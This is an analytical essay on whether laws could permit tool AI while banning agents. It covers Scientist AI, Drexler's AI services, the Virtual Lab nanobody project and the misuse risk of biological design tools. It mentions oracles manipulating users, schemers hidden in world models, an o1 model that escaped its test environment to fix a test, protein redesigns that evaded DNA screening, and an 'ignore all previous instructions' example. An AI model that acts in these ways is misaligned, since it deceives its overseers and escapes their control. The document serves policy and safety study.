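In 2012 the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, was trying to work out how to give a superintelligent agent safe goals. Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that the institute had neglected a simpler option, building a tool instead of an agent. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it. The program has no goal that it could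 advance by misleading the driver.

In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool displays A along with its likely effects and other actions that scored well. Programmers can separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all existing software, so Karnofsky expected that they could build AGI without the execution step.

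Some people replied that a tool would need to gather data, which is an action. Karnofsky answered that the tool's data set could stay fixed while the tool recommended what else to collect, and that people could gradually drop some of their reviews once experience showed that this was safe. This is sensible engineering, but dropping reviews in this way could also turn a legal tool into an illegal agent without anyone deciding that it should.

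Others thought people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky replied that this called for security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents, which is roughly what a ban would be.

However, the separation that Karnofsky relied on to leave out the execution step also lets programmers add it, as today's scaffolds do for language models.

### When the answer itself does the harm

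In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) argued that the danger lies largely in the calculation. No program can score every possible action, so a planner has to search selectively, and very cleverly if the problem is hard. Yudkowsky gave the example of Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. An AI that could improve on such work would have to do original computer science and write its own code, even if it only displayed the result.

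Displaying the result is also harder than it sounds. If a chess program recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. Yudkowsky also imagined a planner that outputs a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, but nobody can verify that the protein will fold as predicted. Biologists could now check the folding with AlphaFold, but they would be relying on one AI to check another.

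Suppose the designers then tell the planner to choose explanations that people understand and act on. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner replies that the patient is certain to die soon, because it predicts that the patient will respond with suicide, which would end the disease at no cost. The reply is only text, but the planner chose it for its effect on the world.

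Karnofsky could fairly answer that this is not his design, since his tool scores actions and then reports the scores in a fixed way. The disagreement is about whether the reporting can stay that simple. It can for a road map, but probably not for a plan with ten thousand parts, because something has to choose which parts to mention.

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* summarises related objections from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which discusses oracles, AIs that only answer questions. An oracle rewarded for accurate answers might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or favour answers that make the world simpler and easier to predict. People can easily check some answers, such as the solution to a puzzle, but not most strategic advice. Bostrom also thought that dangerously "creative" plans would appear only once the software became capable enough, so years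 of safe use with weak tools would be weak evidence that stronger ones are safe.

*Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool could become an agent without manipulating its owner. A good plan uses the owner's resources well, including the AI itself. A tool might therefore honestly recommend that its owner run it as an agent, and the owner might agree.

### Why customers prefer agents

Gwern's own case against tools has an economic premise and a capability premise, and a legal ban affects them very differently.

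The economic premise is that people slow machines down. By Amdahl's law, if a person takes up a share h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. In Gwern's example, a human overseer causes half of a trading program's delay, so even an infinitely fast computer could only double the program's speed. As the AI gets better, a firm gains more by removing the person.

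People can also make a tool's results worse. In "advanced chess", human players used chess programs as assistants, and at first grandmasters chose most of the moves. According to Gwern, from around 2007 human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about ordinary software, noting that a car's stability control doesn't ask the driver for permission, because the driver's advice wouldn't be worth the trouble of getting it.

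Events since then mostly support this premise. Companies released chatbots, then built agents from them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, attributes this shift to customer demand.

A law can counter the economic pressure to turn tools into agents by making agents a bad investment, for instance through fines or the loss of a licence. If the law binds every company in a market, none of them loses customers to a rival that removed its human reviewers. Gwern accepts that regulation "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

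The pressure to turn tools into agents is hardest to resist when countries compete. Gwern describes how the US Air Force struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones. He also saw signs that the overseers were starting to approve decisions without really reviewing them. A national ban on agents would not bind foreign armies or competitors, so a ban would counter the economic pressure much better as part of a treaty.

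### Why agents may also be more capable

Gwern begins the case for his capability premise by arguing that an agent can always choose to only answer questions. The best agent must therefore be at least as good as the best tool, provided that it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. This proves very little by itself, because the two could be equally good.

Another argument is that a system learns faster when it can choose its own data. Suppose a model has to find the point on a line where the correct label changes from "safe" to "toxic", to within a fraction ε of the line's length. With randomly chosen examples, it needs on the order of 1/ε labels. If it can choose which points are labeled, it can test the midpoint, rule out half of the line and repeat on the other half, which takes about log₂(1/ε) labels. For a precision of one part in a thousand, it needs roughly 1,000 random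 examples or 10 chosen ones. Few real problems are this simple, but the advantage can be large.

AlphaGo is Gwern's best practical example. Its developers first trained it to predict the moves of human players, which took it to about professional level. It became superhuman only after playing against itself and exploring positions missing from the human games.

However, Gwern's definition of an action is much wider than any sensible legal one. It includes a network selecting which parts of an image to focus on, how long to compute and which stored examples to train on next. No court would call a mammogram reader an agent because it uses more computation on the blurry areas. AlphaGo's self-play took place on a simulated board, and a law could allow that too. Developers of permitted tools could therefore keep many of the advantages Gwern attributes to agency. They would lose the advantages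 of learning through free interaction with the real world, which matter more for robots or office work than for mathematics.

Recent evidence is consistent with the premise but doesn't settle it. Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* notes that the length of the tasks AI can complete, as METR measures it, seems to have started growing much faster with the first reasoning model, which was roughly the first model trained as an agent. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* reported that a model from Induction Labs, trained on experience it had discovered for itself, beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a held-out test of work in a computer terminal. But METR's coding tasks and terminal work both reward acting step by step, so a system trained as an agent ought to do well on them. The results don't show how much better such a system would be at predicting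 whether a drug is safe.

A developer could also train a model as an agent and then sell it as a tool that only answers questions. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that training AI to be more effective also tends to make it more driven, and cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. If training leaves such tendencies in the weights, removing the tools and the loop limits what the model can do but doesn't make it like Google Maps.

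A ban on agents cannot close the capability gap between agents and tools, so a country that cheated would have an advantage over those that complied. A rule that permits only tools is therefore much more stable if tools can be made nearly as capable as agents.

### A system that only estimates probabilities

The most developed plan for such a tool is Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness, and argue that dangerous agency requires all three. A narrow system is safer because its intelligence is limited. Scientist AI would instead be as intelligent as possible, but it would have no goals and could do almost nothing except output probabilities.

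One part of the system, the world model, proposes theories that explain the data. It weighs them by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ 2^(−length of the theory in bits) × P(data | theory)

A theory that is 10 bits longer starts with a weight 1,024 times smaller, so it has to make the data at least 1,024 times more probable to catch up. The other part, the inference machine, averages the theories' predictions to estimate the probability of an answer y to a question x:

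P(y | x, data) = Σ P(y | x, theory) × P(theory | data)

Nobody could compute this sum over all possible theories, so a neural network would learn to approximate it. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system, gives an example. The input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is a probability of 0.05.

A language model estimates which word is likely to come next, not whether a statement is true, so it learns to continue a liar's text as the liar would. LawZero wants to label the training data so that it records a disputed sentence only as something a certain person wrote at a certain time. A predictor trained on this data then has to estimate separately whether the sentence is true. It would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as something somebody wrote rather than as a command.

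As the other safeguard, LawZero would train the predictor only on a fixed data set, so that the effects of its answers never influence the training. If training instead rewarded a predictor for what happened after people read its answers, it could learn to choose predictions that it can make come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the team's World Cup result correctly. The player can predict a defeat and then lose on purpose.

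Designers could then use the predictor to check its own answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare the probability of harm if the system releases an answer, p, with the probability if it stays silent, p₀. The system withholds the answer when

ln[p / (1 − p)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

exceeds a chosen threshold. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the system estimates a 30% chance that answering would lead to harm. If the chance were 1% otherwise, the difference would be about 3.7, and any reasonable threshold would block the answer.

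Scientist AI also partly addresses Gwern's point about choosing data. In the 2025 plan, the system estimates which experiment would reduce its uncertainty most, and people decide whether to carry it out. This is Karnofsky's answer about data collection with the mathematics added. It keeps much of the benefit of well-chosen data, but there is still a delay while people do the work.

### What LawZero has shown so far

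Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. By late 2026 the group had published a detailed design and a mathematical safety argument, but no working Scientist AI. The only experiment on LawZero's list of research tested whether existing language models can detect disturbances in their own internal activity, not whether a predictor can match an agent.

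The safety argument in the 2026 paper runs roughly as follows. For serious harm to get past the check, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few possible predictors do this. Training doesn't reward the pattern and penalises the errors it requires, so it is unlikely to produce such a predictor.

Bengio and colleagues prove a bound of this kind, but their proof assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among those that fit the data about equally well. They give reasons for this assumption but have not yet tested it on a real system. They also specify what the labelling of the training data must achieve, without providing a finished method. Labelling is probably the harder engineering problem, because the designers would have to process an enormous amount of text and decide what in it counts as a direct observation.

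LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), proposes experiments to test the assumptions behind Scientist AI. Until LawZero runs them, Scientist AI is a serious research plan but not evidence that society can have the benefits of agents without building them.

### Objections to Scientist AI

A prediction can change what it predicts, and sometimes any one of several predictions would come true if the system announced it. A system that can choose among them has some power over events. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for the probability on the assumption that nobody sees the answer. This removes the choice but makes predictions somewhat less accurate. An election forecast made this way, for example, may be slightly wrong once newspapers print it.

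Another worry is that a theory inside the world model could contain a hidden agent that gives good predictions until it has a chance to do harm. Bengio and colleagues reply that the instructions for such an agent would make the theory longer, and therefore much less probable, and would waste computation. This is only moderately reassuring, because any good theory of human affairs already has to describe people who scheme, so a hidden schemer might not add much length. The 2025 paper calls for more research on this threat.

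Yudkowsky's objection also still partly applies. A question such as "does this gene cause this disease?" has one correct probability, which leaves little room for a dangerous answer. When someone asks for a plan, however, many plans could work, and the system has to search for a good one. Bengio and colleagues concede that the risks of goal-seeking could return if people ask for plans, and they rely on the harm check to stop harmful ones. The design therefore seems much safer for answering scientific questions than for making plans.

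The hardest objection for lawmakers is that Scientist AI could easily be turned into an agent. A user could ask what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer, add the result to the next question and repeat. A short program, known as scaffolding, could automate this. Bengio and colleagues describe this procedure and conclude that technical measures aren't enough without laws and treaties. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the project, makes the point more sharply by calling the absence of scaffolding "a governance commitment". LawZero is also researching agents built on the predictor, with the harm check in place. Scientist AI might reduce the benefits lost under a ban on agents, but the ban would still be needed to stop people from turning it into one.

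### A rule that permits tools and bans agents

Since the same weights can serve as a tool or an agent, a regulator can't permanently certify a general model as a tool. A ban on agents has to regulate how people use models. Regulators could enforce that against companies that run models on their own servers, but for open-weight models the rule would depend mostly on users' honesty.

The rule would also have to define human approval. Suppose a coding assistant proposes a command every 12 seconds and a programmer clicks "yes" each time. The assistant is still a tool under Karnofsky's definition, since a person takes the last step, but nobody is really checking the commands. Lawmakers could limit how many steps a system may plan or take between human decisions. Such a limit is easier to write down than a requirement to pay careful attention, and Bengio and colleagues list short planning horizons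 among the ways to make agents safer.

A ban on every agent would also cover stability control and self-driving cars, which few people want to outlaw. Bengio and colleagues think narrow agents might be safe to run if their limited abilities make a loss of control unlikely enough. A workable ban would therefore apply to general agents. Regulators would again have to measure generality, as they would under Aguirre's test, in which autonomy is only one condition.

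The draft laws don't clearly protect a very capable tool either. If Scientist AI succeeded, it might beat people at most cognitive tasks, which would make it superintelligence under the wording of S. 5493 even if it had no goals. It would probably also accelerate AI research, which is one of the uses its designers intend. Lawmakers who want to encourage research on such tools would have to exempt it explicitly.

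A ban on general agents could shrink the market that pays for them and keep millions of them out of ordinary use, which seems worthwhile even if enforcement is patchy. It is much less adequate against superintelligence, because a single violation could be catastrophic. A short program would be enough to turn a superintelligent tool into a superintelligent agent, and anyone who stole the weights could write it. For models that would be dangerous as agents, the tool exemption is safe only if a few closely supervised operators hold the weights. Otherwise the law has to limit how capable the models become, as MIRI's draft tries to do by limiting training compute.

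## What happens when permitted systems are combined?

Even if a regulator classifies every AI system correctly, people could combine permitted systems into a dangerous one. For example, a protein model can't plan a research project and a chatbot is poor at predicting how proteins fold, but a short program can pass messages between them so that the chatbot does the planning and the protein model makes the predictions.

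### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, saw such combinations mainly as a safer route to very capable AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that many AI services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources, could together do everything people expect from a superintelligent agent. The collection would have general intelligence without having to be an agent with its own goals.

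Drexler's standard example of a service is translation. A superb translator would need deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, because people write about those subjects. But each job consists of turning one text into another, so the translator doesn't need to make plans about the world. Some services would develop new services, so the collection could eventually cover almost any task.

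Something has to send each task to the right service. Drexler suggests describing tasks and services as vectors, which are lists of numbers, so that a task's vector is close to those of the services that can do it. For a task t, the system would look for the service s with the highest

similarity(t, s) = (t · s) / (‖t‖ × ‖s‖)

A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means that the task and the service are unrelated. This matching is a lookup that involves no planning, and online shops already match searches to products in roughly the same way.

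Larger projects need more structure. In Drexler's design for an engineering system, one component talks to the client and another turns the client's wishes into technical specifications. Other components then propose, simulate and score designs, while people oversee the process.

Drexler doubts that such a collection of services would act like a single agent. Services can compete for the same task or criticise each other's proposals, and a client who distrusts one service can use a competing one. A service that works as a fixed function can't negotiate a secret deal with another.

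However, Drexler accepts that people could combine services into something that behaves like a fully general agent, and that agent-like behaviour might emerge without anyone intending it. He also sees "no bright line between agents and non-agents", which is awkward for drafters because a law that permits services and bans agents needs such a line.

### Ngo's overseer

Ngo (2019), an AI researcher who had discussed the ideas with Drexler, agreed in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that services might replace people in most intellectual jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But Ngo saw a dilemma, because it is hard to make sure that a powerful service is safe and also hard to combine weak services into something that can compete with a unified agent.

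One reason is that many tasks are hard to split between services. While writing the critique, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it constantly. It isn't clear how one service could maintain that impression while another wrote the essay. Developers could let training find the best way to divide the work, but then people might not understand what each part did. Ngo argues that if the result still counted as a system of services, the lobes of a human brain would too.

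Ngo's most important objection for a ban concerns the "overseer", a service that combines the others to perform new tasks. It would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out and monitor long plans. If it had goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer from bounded services too, in which case their disagreement would be about how well such an overseer could compete.

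The success of language models has strengthened Ngo's side of the argument. Drexler expected developers to strip out abilities that a task doesn't need, so an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's route. But today's chatbots can translate a menu and plan a road trip with the same weights, and companies have found it practical to adapt one general model to thousands of jobs.

Drexler has since given general models a place in the scheme. Drexler's essay *Orchestrating Intelligence* describes models that direct specialised agents, and treats being a generalist as one more specialised role. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler proposes that rival AI planners suggest and criticise options, people choose a plan, specialised systems carry it out within fixed budgets, and other systems monitor the results. Drexler expects this structure to make the whole system trustworthy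 even when some components aren't.

This is a sensible way to combine systems safely, and it resembles how large institutions already work. But a law can't assume people will do it this way, because somebody could take the same components and leave out the rival planners, the monitors and the human choice.

### How the Virtual Lab designed nanobodies

The Virtual Lab project shows what combined systems can do. Kyle Swanson, John Pak, James Zou and their colleagues published it in *Nature* in July 2025, according to *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job*, an account from CZ Biohub, Pak's own institute. They wanted proteins that would bind to new variants of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19.

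Stanford University's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025) describes how a human researcher gave the problem to a language-model agent that played the head of the laboratory. This agent decided what expertise the project needed and created an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine-learning specialist, all also language-model agents. Another agent acted as a critic.

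The agents worked through meetings, which Zou describes in *The Virtual Lab of AI Scientists*. A meeting starts with an agenda, the specialists respond, the critic comments, and the lead agent draws the discussion together and asks further questions. After several rounds, the lead agent writes a summary. The system can also run several meetings in parallel and merge the results.

The agents chose to work on nanobodies, which are smaller and simpler than ordinary antibodies, partly because small proteins are easier to model. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, a commentary on the project, add that the agents preferred improving known nanobodies to inventing new ones. They started from four and built a process that used three existing programs:

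1. ESM, a protein language model, scored possible mutations by how plausible they were.
2. AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how each promising mutant would fit against the virus's spike protein.
3. Rosetta, a molecular modelling program, estimated how strongly the two would bind.

The process combined these scores into one number, kept the best mutants and repeated the cycle. Within a few days, the agents had produced 92 designs.

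Pak's laboratory then made and tested the proteins. More than 90% were soluble, which suggests that the mutations had not ruined their structure. Two gained useful new abilities. A mutant of a nanobody called Nb21 bound to the variants JN.1 and KP.3, and a mutant of another, Ty1, bound to JN.1, which the original Ty1 could not do. Both mutants also bound to the original Wuhan strain.

Two out of 92 is a respectable result for a few days of design work, but neither nanobody is a medicine. Kim and colleagues point out that binding to the virus doesn't show that a nanobody neutralises it or is safe in people.

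Humans wrote only about 1% of the words in the agents' conversations, but they had more control than this figure suggests. Zou's team chose the problem, ruled out ideas that would be impractical to test, and supplied programs when the agents asked for them. They could also read every transcript and redirect the project. Pak's group could have refused, in a few words, to make any of the proteins.

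### Would the Virtual Lab be exempt?

Most of the parts would be legal under a typical ban, although for different reasons.

| Part | Likely status |
|---|---|
| ESM and AlphaFold-Multimer | Exempt as narrow AI |
| Rosetta | Exempt, if it counts as AI at all |
| The language model | Not narrow, but legal if the ban allows existing models |
| The program that runs the meetings | Ordinary software |
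| The laboratory tests | Human work, outside the ban |

The combined system is harder to classify. Its task was narrow, but Zou says it could work in many other sciences with some modifications. It also chose its own steps over several days, which makes it an agent, even though people decided what happened in the physical laboratory.

Under three of the proposals for a ban, whether the combined system is allowed would in effect depend on its language model, as with a coding agent, so adding the protein programs makes little difference. MIRI's agreement would allow the system, ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* probably would not, and the result of Aguirre's test would depend on how general the model is.

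Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a court could find a combination of systems illegal even if each system was legal on its own. One of the Act's precursor characteristics is the capacity to "uplift" the design of biological weapons. Agents that can redesign proteins with expert software might have that capacity even if the language model and the protein programs, taken separately, did not.

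A 2026 system used many copies of one internal model as agents to find OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. It had more autonomy than the Virtual Lab and included no narrow AI. The work required no laboratory tests, so people were less of a bottleneck. A rule about connecting language models to scientific tools would hardly affect such a system.

### Why training limits don't register a combination

The If Anyone Builds It draft treaty comes fairly close to covering combinations. Article I forbids superintelligence "by any means", and Article II defines AI as a computational system, which need not be a single model. A system assembled from permitted parts would be illegal if it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

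It would be hard to prove that a combined system is prohibited, because connecting existing systems requires no training and so doesn't trigger the draft's presumption about unauthorised training runs. The draft's definition of frontier methods also excludes those that "do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting". Inspectors would have to rely on the destruction test, which nobody can safely run.

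The exclusion is understandable, because few people want inspectors to police how people word questions to a chatbot. But people can improve a combined system a good deal without changing its weights. In TextGrad, a method Zou describes, a language model criticises an answer and the system uses the criticism to revise the prompt. For example, it might change "think step by step" to "think step by step and verify each step".

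Zou reports that TextGrad improved results on difficult programming problems, molecule design and radiotherapy planning. TextGrad has a similar purpose to training but probably wouldn't count as a training run under the draft, which defines parameters as things like a network's weights. Zou's group has also fine-tuned agents on summaries of scientific papers. That would count as training, but presumably at far too small a scale to need approval.

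A small combination wouldn't need monitored hardware either. Suppose that a team of agents runs on DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, and processes 10 million tokens during a project. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes

2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 7.4 × 10^17 FLOP

The 16 chips that MIRI's agreement leaves unmonitored could do this in about 46 seconds at the speed its drafters assume for training. Generating text uses chips much less efficiently than training does, but even at a hundredth of that speed, the computing would take only about 77 minutes.

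Larger teams of agents would need data centres that inspectors monitor. But the inspectors would first check for new training, and a team of agents would pass that check because it only runs models that have already been trained. Scher and colleagues recognise the general problem. They write that if a model could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and the controls would be more invasive.

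### What should a rule attach to?

Drafters could write rules for the model, the assembled system, the operator or the use. Each kind of rule would miss some dangerous combinations.

| Rule attaches to | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The same weights wherever people use them | Abilities that depend on tools or on many copies |
| The assembled system | What the parts can do together | Systems that change often or have no single owner |
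| The operator | Organisations that run large teams of agents | People who run small systems in private |
| The use | Forbidden purposes, whatever the parts | Unintended harm, and violations that come to light too late |

A model has the clearest boundary, but even that is less clear than it looks. Drexler describes a translation network from 2017 in which a managing component sends fragments of a sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. Engineers treat this as one model because developers train the parts together. If the law treated single models more leniently than combinations, or the reverse, developers would have a reason to describe their systems as whichever type it favored.

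A rule for assembled systems would address the danger most directly, but the regulator would have to know which components belong to each system. A user could rent a language model from one company, send protein sequences to another company's server and run Rosetta on a laptop, and no supplier would see the whole system. The system may also change during a project, as the Virtual Lab did when Zou's team gave the agents new programs. Requiring approval for every new program would be tedious, but without any approvals the regulator's description of the system would soon be outdated. A list of narrow tools that operators may add without further approval would avoid most of this trouble.

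Rules for operators suit large companies. A licence could cap the number of agents and require the company to keep transcripts and get human approval before agents do anything outside their computers. The Virtual Lab already worked much like this. Such a licence wouldn't stop somebody from secretly running an open-weight model on 16 chips, but that person couldn't run nearly as many agents as OpenAI.

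A rule about use would restrict science the least, because it could allow agents to design nanobodies but forbid them to improve AI. It works best when a person chooses the forbidden purpose, because agents may depart from their assigned task even when the operator has followed the rule. Punishment also helps little if the violation has already produced a system that nobody can switch off.

The most practical superintelligence ban would probably limit models and back that limit with licences for anyone who runs large teams of agents. Rules on how systems are used can deal with particular dangers, but they are too easy to break in secret to serve as the main barrier.

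### Is the planner the decisive part?

The protein programs in the Virtual Lab are easier to replace than the language model. If AlphaFold-Multimer had been unavailable, the agents could have tried another way to predict structures, though their designs might have been worse. But without the language model, the protein programs would not have run until a person decided how to use them.

Some combinations can cause harm even if no part of them plans. Trading programs, for instance, can drive down a price by reacting to each other. Once the agents had built their process for designing nanobodies, an ordinary script could have kept running it, but it would have designed only nanobodies. To threaten human control more generally, a combination would have to handle new situations in many fields, and some part of it would have to work out what to do next.

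Drexler's vector lookup can match a clearly described task to a service, but it can't turn a goal such as curing a disease into a list of tasks. If developers learned to build a strong planner entirely from narrow services, a rule about planners would have no single model to restrict. The Virtual Lab and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes system aren't evidence that this can be done, since both use general models.

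Restricting capable general planners would therefore address most of the danger of losing control of combined systems, and drafters could let people connect narrow tools to each other freely. But it is hard to decide which planners are too capable. Kim and colleagues report that agents with specialist roles and a critic developed coherent strategies, while teams of generic agents repeated themselves and often failed to agree on a strategy. They conclude that the quality of a team's work depends on how the team is organised as well as on the underlying model.

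Evaluators who test a language model alone could therefore underestimate it. They should give it good tools, run many copies, organise them in the best way currently known, and leave a margin for better methods not yet invented. The sponsors' September summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act offers a possible legal basis for this, because its definition of superintelligence includes AI that someone could *easily modify* to reach the required level. A regulator could not practically apply that phrase to every possible combination of software, but applying it only to general planners would let the regulator act before somebody added the last short program needed to reach that level.

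A rule about planners in practice applies to general-purpose models, including those already in use. If a ban lets people keep a planner that would be dangerous in a well-organised team, restricting protein models won't make that planner much safer. If the remaining planners are weak, most combinations of narrow tools will be only as dangerous as the people directing them, though people with some biological tools could still be very dangerous.

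## How dangerous are the narrow systems that would be exempt?

A ban aimed at AI that escapes human control can leave out a protein model because it has no plans of its own, but people can still misuse it. Smith, Rose and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, describe AI-enabled biological tools as "narrow but highly capable" and warn that they could help with several steps in developing a biological weapon (*How the UK Government should address the misuse risk from AI-enabled biological tools*).

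Other narrow systems can also be misused. Software that searches for medicines can propose poisons, and a program that finds security flaws can help an intruder. Biology is the hardest case because some biological agents spread from person to person, so a weapon may harm more people than it first reaches.

### Wider access and a higher ceiling

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) argues that language models and biological design tools add to the risk of biological misuse in different ways. Language models mostly give more people access to what experts already know, because they can explain research papers, help plan a project and troubleshoot experiments. Design tools mostly increase the maximum harm a skilled group could cause.

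Sandbrink's main example of the access problem is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. Its lead scientist had a PhD in virology and access to relevant written protocols, but could not make one crucial procedure work. A good AI laboratory assistant might have helped, but a design tool probably would not have, because the cult was struggling with methods that already existed.

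Governments are more likely to benefit from an increase in the maximum harm biological weapons can cause. The United States developed biological weapons in the 1960s but never included them in its war plans, partly because they might have harmed its own troops. Sandbrink worries that design tools could make such weapons more predictable and therefore more attractive to states.

In rough terms,

expected harm ≈ capable groups × chance that each one attacks × damage per attack

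Language models mainly increase the number of capable groups, while biological design tools mainly increase the damage each group could cause. Because these numbers multiply, each kind of AI makes the other more dangerous. A ban that froze general models but exempted biological tools would slow the growth in the number of capable groups, which would indirectly make the exempted tools somewhat safer, but it would not limit the damage that a group with its own experts could cause.

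The distinction is becoming less clear. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center says that open-source biological tools, along with language models, lower barriers in the near term. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation from the research institute RAND Europe, Zakaria (2026) argues that the risk changes fundamentally when somebody connects a design tool to a general-purpose model that can plan. The Virtual Lab's researchers did this for a good purpose.

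Sandbrink also thought that design tools might eventually make it possible to create pathogens that threaten human existence. This is unlikely, since very few people would want to make such a pathogen and doing so would take skill, time and money. Even so, that possibility weakens the drafters' case for exempting systems whose misuse they expect humanity to survive.

### Designing a working virus

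Genome models have progressed from designing single genes to designing whole viruses. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used Evo 2 and its predecessor to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, not people. They released the work in September 2025, and *Science* published it in August 2026.

The team started from a well-studied phage with only 11 genes. They trained the models further on about 15,000 genomes of related phages, generated thousands of candidates and filtered them by computer. They then made and tested nearly 300, and 16 of them (about 5%) worked.

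The new phages have clear medical value. Doctors can treat some bacterial infections with phages, but bacteria become resistant. A mixture of the new phages quickly overcame bacteria that resisted the original phage, while a comparable mixture of natural phages could not.

The experiment also showed that a narrow model can help people make a working virus unlike any known one. However, King and colleagues chose an unusually easy case, a virus with a small genome that laboratories had studied for decades. Without the extra training, the models could not reproduce even the original phage. None of six standard programs could find all 11 of its genes, so the team also had to write new software to find them. Designing a virus that infects people would be much harder, and the experiment did not measure how much harder.

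### Can DNA companies recognise a disguised protein?

A biological design is harmless until somebody makes it, which usually means ordering DNA from a company. Many of these companies check orders against known dangerous sequences. Sandbrink warned in 2023 that design tools could get past these checks by designing a protein that works like a known toxin but has a very different sequence.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used open-source protein design software to write altered versions of proteins that DNA synthesis companies ought to flag. They then ran the sequences through the companies' screening programs, which missed thousands of them.

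The researchers worked with four DNA synthesis companies on the tests and the repair, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary on the website of Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist and co-author. GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, reports that the updated programs caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial.

The 3% figure does not measure the chance of a successful attack, because the altered proteins existed only as computer predictions and many of them might not have worked. An attacker would also have to get past any checks on who is ordering, and then do the laboratory work. But the test used relatives of proteins that experts already worry about. An outside scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting dangerous proteins nobody has seen before remains a significant challenge.

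The repair is encouraging because researchers looked for the weakness before an attacker was known to have used it, and the companies had updated software by the time the study came out. Other safeguards for biological AI have no comparable record of testing and improvement.

### How many biological tools are worrying?

RAND Europe and CLTR tried to answer this question with an index. According to Zakaria, they collected 1,131 AI-enabled biological tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and selected 57 leading ones. They scored these on abilities that could help someone cause harm, and on how mature and easily available each tool was. The counts below come from RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, except the last, which is the remainder.

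| Rating | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

At least eight of the 13 red tools (over 60%) are open source. Several of the 13 can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity, which is also useful for designing vaccines.

Fattahi's (2026) summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 23% as the share of high-performing biological tools with "misuse potential". The figure appears to come from the index. If so, it counts only the tools that call for action, though some amber tools presumably have misuse potential too. The 23% also doesn't apply to all 1,131 tools, because the raters selected the most advanced ones.

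Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not name the 57 tools, so outsiders also can't check the ratings. Keeping the names private is sensible, but it means lawmakers have to trust the raters. Lawmakers can still learn from the index that narrow biological tools vary enormously in risk. About half of even the leading ones need no immediate action, so a rule that treated them all as weapons or all as safe would be crude.

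Developers in 76 countries made the tools, and developers in 24 countries made the leading 57, so a single country's law would reach only some of them. Most of the leading 57 had appeared within the previous 18 months, so any fixed list would soon be out of date.

### Are laboratory skill and data still the bottleneck?

Sceptics think most of the alarm is premature. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the available studies did not support the popular concerns. It recommended that researchers examine every step in producing a harmful biological agent, including obtaining materials, specialised skills and laboratories, and not only what a model knows about biology.

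Skill is an obstacle because much of it is never written down. Sandbrink distinguishes physical skills, such as handling a pipette, from the small adjustments that experienced people make but rarely record. An AI assistant may be able to explain the adjustments, but it can't replace the practice that physical skills require.

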